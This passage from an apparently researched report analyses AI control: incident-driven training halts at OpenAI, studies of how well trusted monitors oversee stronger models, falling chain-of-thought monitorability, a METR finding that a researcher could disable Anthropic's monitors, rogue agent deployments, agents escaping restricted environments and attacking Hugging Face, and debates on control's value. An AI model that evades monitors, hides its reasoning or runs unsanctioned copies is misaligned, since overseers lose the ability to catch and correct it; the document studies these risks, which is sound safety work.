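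This makes a company with slightly older models the most realistic of the three baselines for a halt that affects one model. Those older models may also be untrusted. OpenAI's other models were less capable or less worrying than Astra, but the company hadn't shown that they had no hidden aims. The September halt covered all of OpenAI's most capable models at once, so it would have left fewer good substitutes.

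When OpenAI restored its training system in July, computing use stayed far below its earlier level while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new rules. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for Astra-class training went to testing the safety and security improvements. New safeguards can therefore slow research temporarily, even if they cause little delay once teams are used to them.

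### Whether better control would shorten the halts

A sceptic can point out that the companies used untrusted models first and dealt with the problems afterwards. Neither company waited for a breakthrough in control before giving its models most of the coding. Both stopped only after something had gone wrong, and other research continued. The claim that making untrusted models usable speeds up AI self-improvement then fails at its first step, because the companies were already using them.

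The halts support the claim better. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards each time before resuming. After the September incident, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training. If it had already had those safeguards, the incident might not have happened, or the repairs might have taken days less. On this reading, control should be compared with a company using its models until an incident forces it to stop, and the research gained through control is the research that company would have lost during the halt.

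So far that gain would have been small. The two-week pause and an 11-day pause in September total 25 days. If all research stopped on those days and OpenAI had no other losses between May and October, avoiding both pauses would have made the company about 16% faster over the half-year. If researchers lost only the benefit of the newest models, which the earlier estimate from Anthropic's code output put at nearly 40%, they lost about one week of progress, and avoiding that would have made the company about 4% faster. These figures, calculated for this report, leave out the undisclosed halt and any delay to the largest run. The true loss could also be smaller, because OpenAI moved much of its computing power to other work.

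Monitoring might offset a gain of a few percent, so it isn't clear that control has sped up AI research at all in 2026. But halts, like fixed review periods, would delay more progress as research sped up. Near the end of Chan and colleagues' timetable, a two-week halt would delay a whole doubling of software, so a control method that prevented the halt would speed up research a great deal, even if it did exactly what today's methods do.

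Monitoring can lead a company to stop using a model, as well as help it resume. OpenAI found the long-horizon model's behaviour because it was watching a limited group of users, and a company that watched less closely might have kept the model in use for months. Better monitoring could therefore slow research at first by revealing more reasons to stop. People outside the company may also demand a slower pace if they see the failures.

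Better control will keep shortening halts only if companies continue to make adequate safeguards a condition for proceeding. Their commitments to do so are weak. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under a policy like that, a company in a close race would keep using an inadequately controlled model, so better control would make the work safer without adding any AI labour.

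By June Anthropic was saying it expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but the systems to verify this don't exist yet. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. Even so, it paused its higher-risk training environments later that summer without any such agreement. A company may be willing to stop part of its work for a few weeks even if it wouldn't stop all of it.

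OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself which systems those are. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. A rule that required adequate oversight before new models could be used would support the claim, but Ghaffary reported that President Trump had rejected the idea of new rules by mid-September.

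Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a company's safeguards were good enough to justify restarting. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept agents' actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could record when a model was withdrawn, what staff used instead and which safeguard allowed its return. OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model leaves out all three.

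## Whether trusted monitors keep up with stronger models

Whether a monitor can recognise what a model is doing wrong depends on the gap between their abilities. A stronger monitor that a company can trust raises the control limit, so the company can use stronger untrusted models. The company will eventually reach the limit if its other models improve while its monitors stay the same. Faster AI research could widen the gap between monitors and models.

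### Games between overseers and attackers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the gap by having language models play games against each other. In each game an overseer tries to catch or stop an attacker. They matched the models against each other in both roles and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker. The overseer's chance of winning is

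p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H is the attacker's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the attacker is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each AI model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They model a player's rating in a game as rising linearly with its general ability between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the player can't play the game at all, and above the upper one, more ability doesn't help.

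If the lines are equally steep, meaning overseers and attackers gain equally from general ability, the overseer's chance depends only on the gap in ability between them. If attackers gain more, the same gap becomes more dangerous as both models improve, so a company would have to keep narrowing the gap between its monitors and its best models. If overseers gain more, the company can tolerate a larger gap as the models improve.

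| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one secret opponent among them | Both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Overseers | 9.4% |

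With a 400-point gap in general ability, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The success rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds of success. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 80% of the time would all work only about half the time.

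These rates are far too low for a company to rely on. Even the rate for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. But the rates depend heavily on the rules of each game. In Wargames, stronger attackers did no better than weaker ones, so their extra ability can't explain the overseer's low success rate. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their programs worked, but their working programs were no more likely to fool the overseer. The models were also only playing roles the researchers assigned. The games are stronger evidence that oversight tends to get harder as the gap widens than of how large a gap is safe.

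### Tests with longer tasks

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) used tasks closer to real work. Agents had to complete a software task and a side task that the monitor didn't know about. The monitor read a record of the work and estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of runs without a side task would trigger it.

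METR found that stronger monitors caught more side tasks, and stronger agents got more past them. When monitors couldn't see an agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often side tasks went uncaught. This ratio is four for an agent with a four-hour horizon and a monitor with a one-hour horizon, and also for an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a monitor with a ten-hour horizon. If the pattern holds, monitoring would work about as well for the second pair, although both models are much stronger.

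The study had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and few agents seriously tried to hide what they were doing. METR hadn't trained the agents to hide their actions, and it hadn't tried hard to improve the monitors. Better agents or monitors could change the result in either direction. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it wants to find scaling laws for automated monitors, but this study is too small to provide one.

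*The Oversight Gap* (2026) suggests that some failures have little to do with ability. Nine language models had to detect a signal that a 20-line program could identify perfectly. Even when the signal was strongest, they averaged 60.9%, not far above guessing. The more capable models did no better, though a sample of nine can rule out only a large effect of capability. When told what to compare, the same models scored 99.7% and 100%.

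A company might improve its monitors cheaply by giving them better instructions, if it knows what to look for. The signal in this experiment didn't get harder to spot, but a stronger model with hidden aims might do something nobody had thought to warn the monitor about.

### How readable a model's reasoning is

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this can help a monitor because training rewards the final answer without directly supervising the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

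Access to the monitored model's reasoning can make up for some of a monitor's weakness. In the detailed results of METR's study, monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it. The study's summary reports a larger improvement of more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning or because monitors already caught it most of the time without them.

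Earlier tests of readability were encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) scored whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al.) found that most of the models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that reinforcement learning did not make models materially harder to monitor, even the largest at the time.

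GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what its reasoning contains. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

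That last result comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to misbehave, so it is evidence of what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and predicts that this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer serve its current purpose in a year.

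Evidence from one model can't establish that reasoning becomes less readable as models improve, but OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously. If the trend continues, oversight will work only with a smaller gap between a company's monitors and its best models. The company could then reach the control limit even if the gap didn't grow.

### What METR found inside the companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) is an outside assessment of how companies oversee the models they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

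METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

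The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks could disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because AI agents have to do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

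This reassurance depends on the reasoning staying readable. METR studied models from before Astra, and its argument is weaker for a model that reveals less in its reasoning. A skilled person could also get past the monitors, so monitors that see only actions might not contain a model with similar skills.

### When trust takes six months

Suppose a company needs six months to establish that a model is fit to monitor others. Its best monitor is always six months behind its newest model. If the company's best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is 7.5 points, and at ten times that pace it is 75 points. If oversight works only when the gap is 15 points or less, it fails once the pace more than doubles.

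This example and the calculations based on it are original to this reference. Nobody has measured how large a gap in points oversight can tolerate, and a one-point gap may not matter equally to monitoring at every level. But METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. If horizons double every 131 days, a six-month delay makes the newest model's horizon about 2.6 times as long as the monitor's. If they doubled ten times as fast, the same delay would make it more than 15,000 times as long.

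If progress held steady at 15 points a year, the six-month delay would never cause oversight to fail, however capable the models became. At more than 30 points a year, oversight would eventually fail even if the models were much weaker. So faster progress can make control fail sooner and at a lower level of capability.

The timetable from Chan and colleagues shows how large this effect could be. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the gap reaches 15 points after about 15 months, when the company's best model is about 26 points above where it started. If progress was previously 15 points a year and full automation cuts the first doubling to one month, the gap reaches 15 points in just under two months, when the best model is only about 10 points above where it started.

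Control could contribute to this problem. If it makes more AI labour usable, and the extra labour speeds up research, the newest models pull further ahead of the monitors that are supposed to contain them. The company would then need better safeguards, even though its existing ones had not got worse.

The result is different if a company trusts a model only because the model is too weak to scheme. The monitor then stays at roughly the same capability level. With a tolerance of 15 points, control fails when the newest model is 15 points above the monitor. Faster progress makes control fail sooner but doesn't change the capability at which it fails.

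### Whether vetting can speed up

The gap doesn't have to widen if a company vets each generation before building the next. If each generation gains 7.5 points and the previous one serves as the monitor, the gap stays at 7.5 points whether a generation takes six months or two weeks. This only works if the company finishes vetting within one generation and the gain per generation doesn't grow much. A 20-point gain would exceed the assumed tolerance in one step.

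OpenAI already vets each generation of models to some extent. While preparing for Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Passing the evaluation doesn't make a model trusted in the sense used here, since OpenAI still monitors everything Astra does inside the company.

Automated research could also shorten the vetting. If vetting and progress both became ten times faster, the six months of vetting would shrink to about 18 days and the gap would stay at 7.5 points. But some of the work may take a fixed amount of time, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of real use. If only half of the vetting became ten times faster, the total would fall to 3.3 months and the gap would be about 41 points. Even if that half took no time, the gap would be 37.5 points.

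Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, use "adaptation lag" to describe the general problem that developers may be unable to test and introduce new safety measures quickly enough as models improve. They say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They also warn developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This limits how far a company can automate its vetting, because the models best able to do the work are the ones it is trying to vet. Chan and colleagues also describe using AI reliably for oversight as an unsolved problem.

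A company could put much more of its AI labour into improving oversight, but that might not be enough. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race in which a company divides its AI labour between capability and oversight research. In one example, the company moves labour to oversight as its models improve, just fast enough to prevent an explosion. Nearly all the labour ends up in oversight, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.

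Oversight still falls behind in this example, because ideas for improving it get harder to find too quickly. When capability quadruples, oversight only doubles. In these equations, oversight would keep pace if its own returns to research were at least 1. The example sets them at 0.5 as an illustration, and nobody knows the real value. The paper also assumes that the ratio of oversight to capability measures safety. Even so, the example is a good reason to measure how quickly oversight research produces improvements, as well as how much companies spend on it, because slower AI progress doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up.

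### Spending more on monitoring

Companies can also give the monitors they already trust more computing power to think about each case. Guan and colleagues found that this made a weak monitor better at overseeing a strong agent, and that it helped more when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning. The extra computing power may therefore help less if reasoning becomes less readable.

A company can make the agent easier to monitor instead. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, while revealing more about what it is doing. In many of their tests, it also helped to ask the agent follow-up questions and show the monitor the agent's further reasoning.

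Monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's tool use for outside customers requires a significant amount, but gives no figure. If stronger models pulled further ahead of trusted monitors, and monitoring took up a growing share of AI labour as a result, the acceleration could end, as in the earlier calculations, unless companies stopped monitoring. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a company able to do enough oversight may still skip it to save time or money.

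### What people can add

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes leading AI companies as generally using a process much like Anthropic's, in which AI monitors flag transcripts and people check them. The reviewers can correct false alarms but never see the cases the monitors miss.

People could not read everything that automated AI researchers would produce. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* estimates that 10,000 of them would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read. If computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, that ratio would reach about a million within four years. The paper adds that people tend to stop checking carefully once a system has been right several times.

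Sending people more cases can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an automatic guard that selects which of an agent's actions a person should review. If the guard refers too few, it lets dangerous actions through. If it refers too many, the reviewer gets tired and starts approving them without proper thought, so the safest number is somewhere in between. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as their workload rises, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data on real reviewers.

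Human review is probably most useful for a few important decisions, such as whether to trust a new model as a monitor. It can't do much to close a gap that affects millions of routine actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no research on scaling human oversight to this much AI work.

### Signals from inside a model

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors may be able to use its internal activity instead. A probe is a small program that looks for patterns in that activity, such as signs that the model recognises it is being tested. A probe doesn't have to be as capable as the model it examines, so probing might work across a much larger capability gap than reading transcripts does. But researchers still have to know which pattern to look for, and a probe that works on one model may not work on its successor.

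Developers might also be able to restore readable reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that strengthens the connection between a model's reasoning and its output. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded reasoning. In models without degraded reasoning, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict for monitors that read the reasoning and for probes.

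This makes it less likely that the decline seen in Astra is permanent. But Anwar and colleagues worked with test models, so a company would have to show that the method works on its largest models. It would also have to repeat the training for each new generation, which adds to the time between systems.

### Trusting the newer model

If a company could show that its newest model had no hidden aims, the gap between its trusted monitors and its strongest model would almost disappear until the next generation. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

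OpenAI has evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. It was also better at staying within the limits it had been given. But if the flagging system relied on Astra's reasoning, some of the fall could reflect the fact that Astra reveals less. Halving visible misbehaviour also does not show that a model never conceals its aims.

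Comprehension Audits reports that no developer has yet demonstrated a complete argument that control makes a powerful, potentially misaligned model safe to use. A company under pressure to keep its monitors close in capability to its best models might accept weaker evidence that a new model is trustworthy and start using it as a monitor too early. If the new model had hidden aims, the capability gap would appear smaller, but the company would no longer have a monitor it could rely on.

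## Whether the research gained can be used in time

If a company is going to reach the control limit, the amount of safety research it can finish and use before then is what matters. Doing this takes both labour and calendar time, and control can add labour while leaving less time.

### How much safety labour fits before the limit

The following calculation, like the others in this section, is original to this reference. It uses Chan and colleagues' equation for full automation. Suppose a company spends a share s of its usable AI labour on safety research and the rest on capability research. At software level A, safety research gets sukA of labour and capability research gets (1 − s)ukA. Software then improves at the rate

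dA/dt = A^(1−β) × [(1 − s)ukA]^λ

While software rises by a small amount, the company gets its monthly safety labour multiplied by the months that the rise takes. Adding these up from the starting level to a fixed control limit gives a total proportional to

u^(1−λ) × s/(1 − s)^λ

If λ is 1, the total safety work done before the company reaches the limit doesn't depend on u, because doubling the usable labour doubles the safety work done each month but halves the number of months. Raising s from 10% to 50% multiplies the total by nine, because safety research gets five times as much labour each month and capability research takes 1.8 times as long to reach the limit.

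| λ | Months to the limit if u doubles | AI safety labour if u doubles | AI safety labour if s rises from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 1.41 times | 6.7 times |
| 1 | 0.5 times | unchanged | 9 times |
| 1.40 | 0.38 times | 0.76 times | 11 times |

If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles, so some extra safety labour remains. If λ is above 1, the company loses months faster than it gains labour. Whatever the value of λ, the share of labour that goes to safety matters much more than the amount of labour that control makes usable. In one week of July 2026, about 12% of Anthropic's AI-run research went to safety. With λ at 1, raising that share to 50% would multiply total safety labour by about seven.

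A company that can't use any AI labour gets no safety labour from AI. The formula doesn't show this when λ is 1 or more, because it assumes that only AI does capability research, so a company without AI would never reach the limit. In reality, its staff would keep improving the software. If the equation includes staff and λ is 1, the total is proportional to s/(1 − s) times the average fraction of capability research labour that AI supplies. The company gets half of the maximum when AI supplies as much of that labour as the staff do, and 90% when AI supplies nine times as much. So the first AI labour that control makes usable adds a lot of safety research. Once AI does nearly all of the work, making more AI labour usable mostly means that the company reaches the limit sooner.

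Human safety researchers always have less time to work when the limit comes sooner. In the earlier example where automation starts with a one-month doubling time, nine doublings take 40 months with staff alone and ten months with half of the AI labour usable. A team of 100 safety researchers would therefore lose 3,000 researcher-months. If the company ran 100,000 AI safety researchers for those ten months, it would gain a million AI researcher-months, and would come out ahead if more than 0.3% of their work could replace work by people. But if only people can do the lost work, no amount of AI labour makes up for it.

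AI safety researchers can duplicate each other's work too, so safety progress may not grow in proportion to labour. Let μ be the equivalent for safety research of λ for capability research. If ideas in safety don't get harder to find, total safety progress is proportional to u^(μ−λ) × s^μ/(1 − s)^λ. When μ equals λ, usable labour doesn't affect the total. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 1, doubling u reduces the total by about 29%. Nobody has measured μ, but it would be low if safety research depends on a few ideas that must be found in sequence.

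### Work that takes months however many researchers there are

People need time to understand a safety result and build it into the next system, and competitors have to adopt it too. Long experiments can't be sped up either.

Governments are slower still. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and would come too late if work on them began only after AI had dangerous capabilities. They give vaccines as an example of a defence that AI can only partly speed up. AI might help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, attack and defence could both happen as fast as AI can work, although slow organisations might still delay defenders.

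Ord adds that self-improvement could produce larger jumps in capability between releases. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

These delays matter a lot because most of the AI safety labour comes late, when software is best. If λ is 1, r is 1.39, all of the AI labour is usable and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 21 months. The last doubling takes less than a month but supplies about 40% of the total safety labour. If people need three months to check a result and put it into use, results from the last three months arrive too late.

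| Time needed to check and adopt a result | Labour used in time, u = 50% (42 months to the limit) | Labour used in time, u = 100% (21 months to the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 76% | 59% |
| 3 months | 47% | 26% |
| 6 months | 26% | 10% |

Both companies in the table do the same amount of safety work, but the faster one can use less of it in time. So control can reduce the amount of useful safety work even when it leaves the total unchanged. If most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, as Clymer and colleagues estimate, the faster company would not have them ready.

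AI could shorten the delays. Chan and colleagues expect that it might speed up safety research and help societies steer and adapt to new technology faster. They cite an experiment in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions, and they suggest that governments use AI in policymaking and prepare emergency plans. But keeping up would take a large improvement. The faster company in the table would have to halve the time it needs to check and adopt results in order to use as much of its safety labour as the slower one does.

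### Research that looks right and isn't

The calculation counts all safety labour as useful. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth argues that much of it won't be. He thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence rather than from the early systems that control is meant for. He expects those early systems to fail mainly by not solving the problem of aligning superintelligence.

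In the path to disaster he considers typical, a company's safety team asks an early system to solve this problem and gets "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test the answer without building the superintelligence it is meant for. It accepts the answer, and the company speeds up self-improvement. No model in this story has hidden aims, so a monitor looking for sabotage would find nothing.

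In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues also expect problems even if AI agents aren't scheming. They criticise a plan in which developers confirm that agents able to run experiments and design evaluations aren't scheming, then let them do a growing share of alignment research. They argue that these agents could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. The company might then deploy a misaligned system by mistake.

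Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading proponent of control, replied to Wentworth that none of this justifies giving control less than about a fifth of safety research effort. He thinks it is clearly valuable to stop early scheming systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. He explained that the field had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes, rather than how to get useful research from such systems, because preventing catastrophes is technically simpler.

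Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not debated it fully. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Other defenders of control in the discussion deny that early systems have to solve the alignment of superintelligence. They hope to use these systems to build AI that is trustworthy and good enough to take over safety research from people, without being superintelligent. A critic answered that even this would need many new research ideas from the controlled models. Agents did this kind of open-ended work badly in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and it is hard for people to check.

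One commenter applied invented numbers to Wentworth's argument, assuming a 10% risk of catastrophe from early systems and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The overall chance of survival is then 0.9%. Halving the first risk raises it to 0.95%, while reducing the second to 98% raises it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both reductions were worth pursuing.

This example leaves out speed. If control sped up progress and this reduced the chance of surviving the second stage by about 5%, from 1% to just under 0.95%, control would have no net benefit. The same proportional reduction would cancel the benefit at any level of second-stage risk. If early systems posed a much larger risk, control could take away more time and still have a net benefit.

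### Whether capability research gains more

Another commenter raised the objection about speed with control's defenders, arguing that companies would use the same techniques to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment, so the gap between the two wouldn't close and might grow faster. The calculation above supports this for a company that already relies on AI for most of its research, keeps its safety share fixed and has a λ near 1.

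A defender conceded that the objection might be right, but said it applies to anything that gives AI developers more options. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) accepts that wider conclusion for alignment research, arguing that much of it speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The defender answered that better trade-offs between safety and usefulness are still a good bet. This is easiest to accept when a company would otherwise use the same models with worse safeguards, because control then adds safety without adding labour.

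Control could also favour safety research if scheming models would otherwise sabotage it more than they sabotage capability research. Suppose sabotage would ruin half of the safety labour and none of the capability labour. Preventing the sabotage would double the useful safety labour without bringing the limit any closer.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether to expect this pattern. A scheming model might hold back capability research too, to avoid being replaced by a successor with different aims. But capability research has clearer measures of success, so bad work there would be harder to hide.

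Clear measures also make capability research easier to automate. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen adds that alignment raises conceptual questions that capability research does not, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when the people it answers to disagree. He also considers it circular to rely on automated oversight, because alignment research has yet to produce a reliable AI overseer. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's response.

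Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, particularly where researchers can check it with experiments or formal methods. He thinks a company could automate a huge amount of that work first and use the results to help automate the rest safely. A commenter on the essay objects that capability research may be easier to automate however hard people work on alignment, partly because researchers can usually restart a failed capability project, while a failure of alignment might be permanent.

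Carlsmith's plan needs enough time to proceed in stages. If a company has 21 months and the first stage takes most of them, little time is left for research that depends on that stage's results. The plan would benefit from control early, when checkable work is plentiful, and from a slower pace later.

### Whether control hides the warnings that would slow companies down

Calendar time also depends on how worried people are. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that control may prevent the moderate accidents that would lead society to act. He expects that most of the AI systems stopped by control would have failed to take over anyway, because states and other institutions already resist takeover by any single agent. Without control, those failures would happen in public rather than inside a company that has every incentive to announce that its safety systems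 worked.

He compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so a great flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

One respondent to the essay expects few accidents to fit this argument. Control would have to be able to prevent them, and they would have to provoke a strong response while carrying little risk of ending in catastrophe. A capable scheming system would do better to sabotage research or run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, and outsiders would never see either. Without monitoring, the company might not see them either, so control would increase the evidence of danger.

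Kulveit answered that evidence seen by a company's safety team is very different from evidence seen by the public. He argued that in aviation, governments acted after fatal accidents even when people in the industry already knew about the problems.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives each side some support. The respondent had not expected public accidents until it was too late to act on them, and this one happened while people could still contain the agents. But it led mainly to short halts and stronger safeguards rather than new rules. A more harmful accident might have prompted a stronger response.

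The 2026 forum post takes Kulveit's concern further, favoring the release of a dangerous model over keeping it for internal research. It calls arguing for weaker control standards immoral, and instead recommends more transparency and less talk of containment. It also concedes that it is doubtful an alarmed public would improve matters. The company's researchers could still use a released model, so releasing it would endanger the public without necessarily slowing the feedback loop. Requiring companies to publish what their monitors catch would address Kulveit's concern with less harm, because the public would get the evidence without an accident.

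### If companies stop, slow down or reserve labour

The calculations so far assume that companies pass the control limit as soon as they can. Some people worry that a software explosion would make control useless, because stopping a model from seizing more chips achieves little if software alone can make it far more powerful. Proponents reply that a more efficient training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it, and that people can decline to do so as long as control works. Control therefore gives a company the option to stop, and the time left depends on whether the company uses it.

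Greenblatt (2025) describes in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* how much time different levels of political will could provide. Strong international cooperation could allow ten years for safety work. The US government might secure one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead over competitors, which he puts at two to nine months.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later drafted for a company in that last position. The company would normally stop raising general capabilities once its models could take over both AI research and safety work, then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy enough for that work. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is usually better than continuing to the highest capability level it could control. Stronger models wouldn't get more safety research done if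 the company had to hold them back until people understood their work.

They don't expect companies to follow the plan. They think companies will probably raise capabilities past the thresholds too quickly, and that even a company that followed the plan might well lose control of its AI.

The table shows how much difference such choices could make, again with λ at 1, r at 1.39 and nine doublings of software before the limit. The first row is the policy of a company that gives 10% of its AI labour to safety and never stops, and the last column compares the other policies with that one.

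| Policy | Months before passing the limit | AI safety labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for safety, no stop | 21 | 1 |
| 50% for safety, no stop | 38 | 9 |
| At most one doubling every three months, spare labour to safety | 29 | 16 |
| One-month stop at the limit, all labour to safety | 22 | 7 |
| Three-month stop at the limit, all labour to safety | 24 | 19 |

A short stop achieves a lot because software is 512 times better at the limit than at the start. The whole AI workforce could put as much labour into safety research in about five days as that research received in the previous 21 months. Duplication would make this labour less productive than it looks, and people couldn't understand all the results in a month. But a three-month stop would also give them time to use earlier results they would otherwise have to abandon.

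A stop also changes the effect of control. When λ is 1, doubling the usable labour leaves total AI safety labour unchanged if there is no stop, but doubles the safety labour done during a stop of fixed length. The effect is roughly the same under a speed limit. If usable labour doubled in the third row of the table, the company would reach the limit only about two months sooner, but its safety labour would rise from 16 to about 42 times the level in the first row. Whether control helps or harms safety research therefore depends heavily on whether something other than research labour determines the speed of AI progress.

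Control might even lengthen the stop. If competitors will reach the limit in 22 months whatever the leader does, a leader that gets there in 20 months can stop for two months before they catch up, while one that gets there in 10 can stop for 12. This advantage disappears if competitors use the same control methods and speed up too.

A company can reserve a share of labour for safety without having to stop. Suppose control raises the usable share of labour from 40% to 80%, and the company gives all of the new labour to safety. If safety previously got 10% of the usable labour, it now gets 11 times as much, and the company reaches the limit no sooner. This would answer most of the objection about speed if the company kept to it. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* points out that Google's plan to use AI for alignment research depends on whether people can trust Google to give that research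 enough computing power.

Governments could support such a policy with compute allocations, tax incentives or prizes for safety research, which Chan and colleagues propose. They also suggest options for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres, as well as tools for verifying that companies and countries keep to agreements on pace. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

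Verification matters because a company that stops alone may be overtaken. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a company that accepts being overtaken, devotes itself entirely to safety and offers the results to whoever passes it. They doubt a chief executive would agree to this plan, and competitors might not use the results. They would also use AI labour to gain time directly, by developing ways to monitor agreements and demonstrating the risks to governments. If that worked, some of the labour that control makes usable would add months before the limit rather than use up the existing ones.
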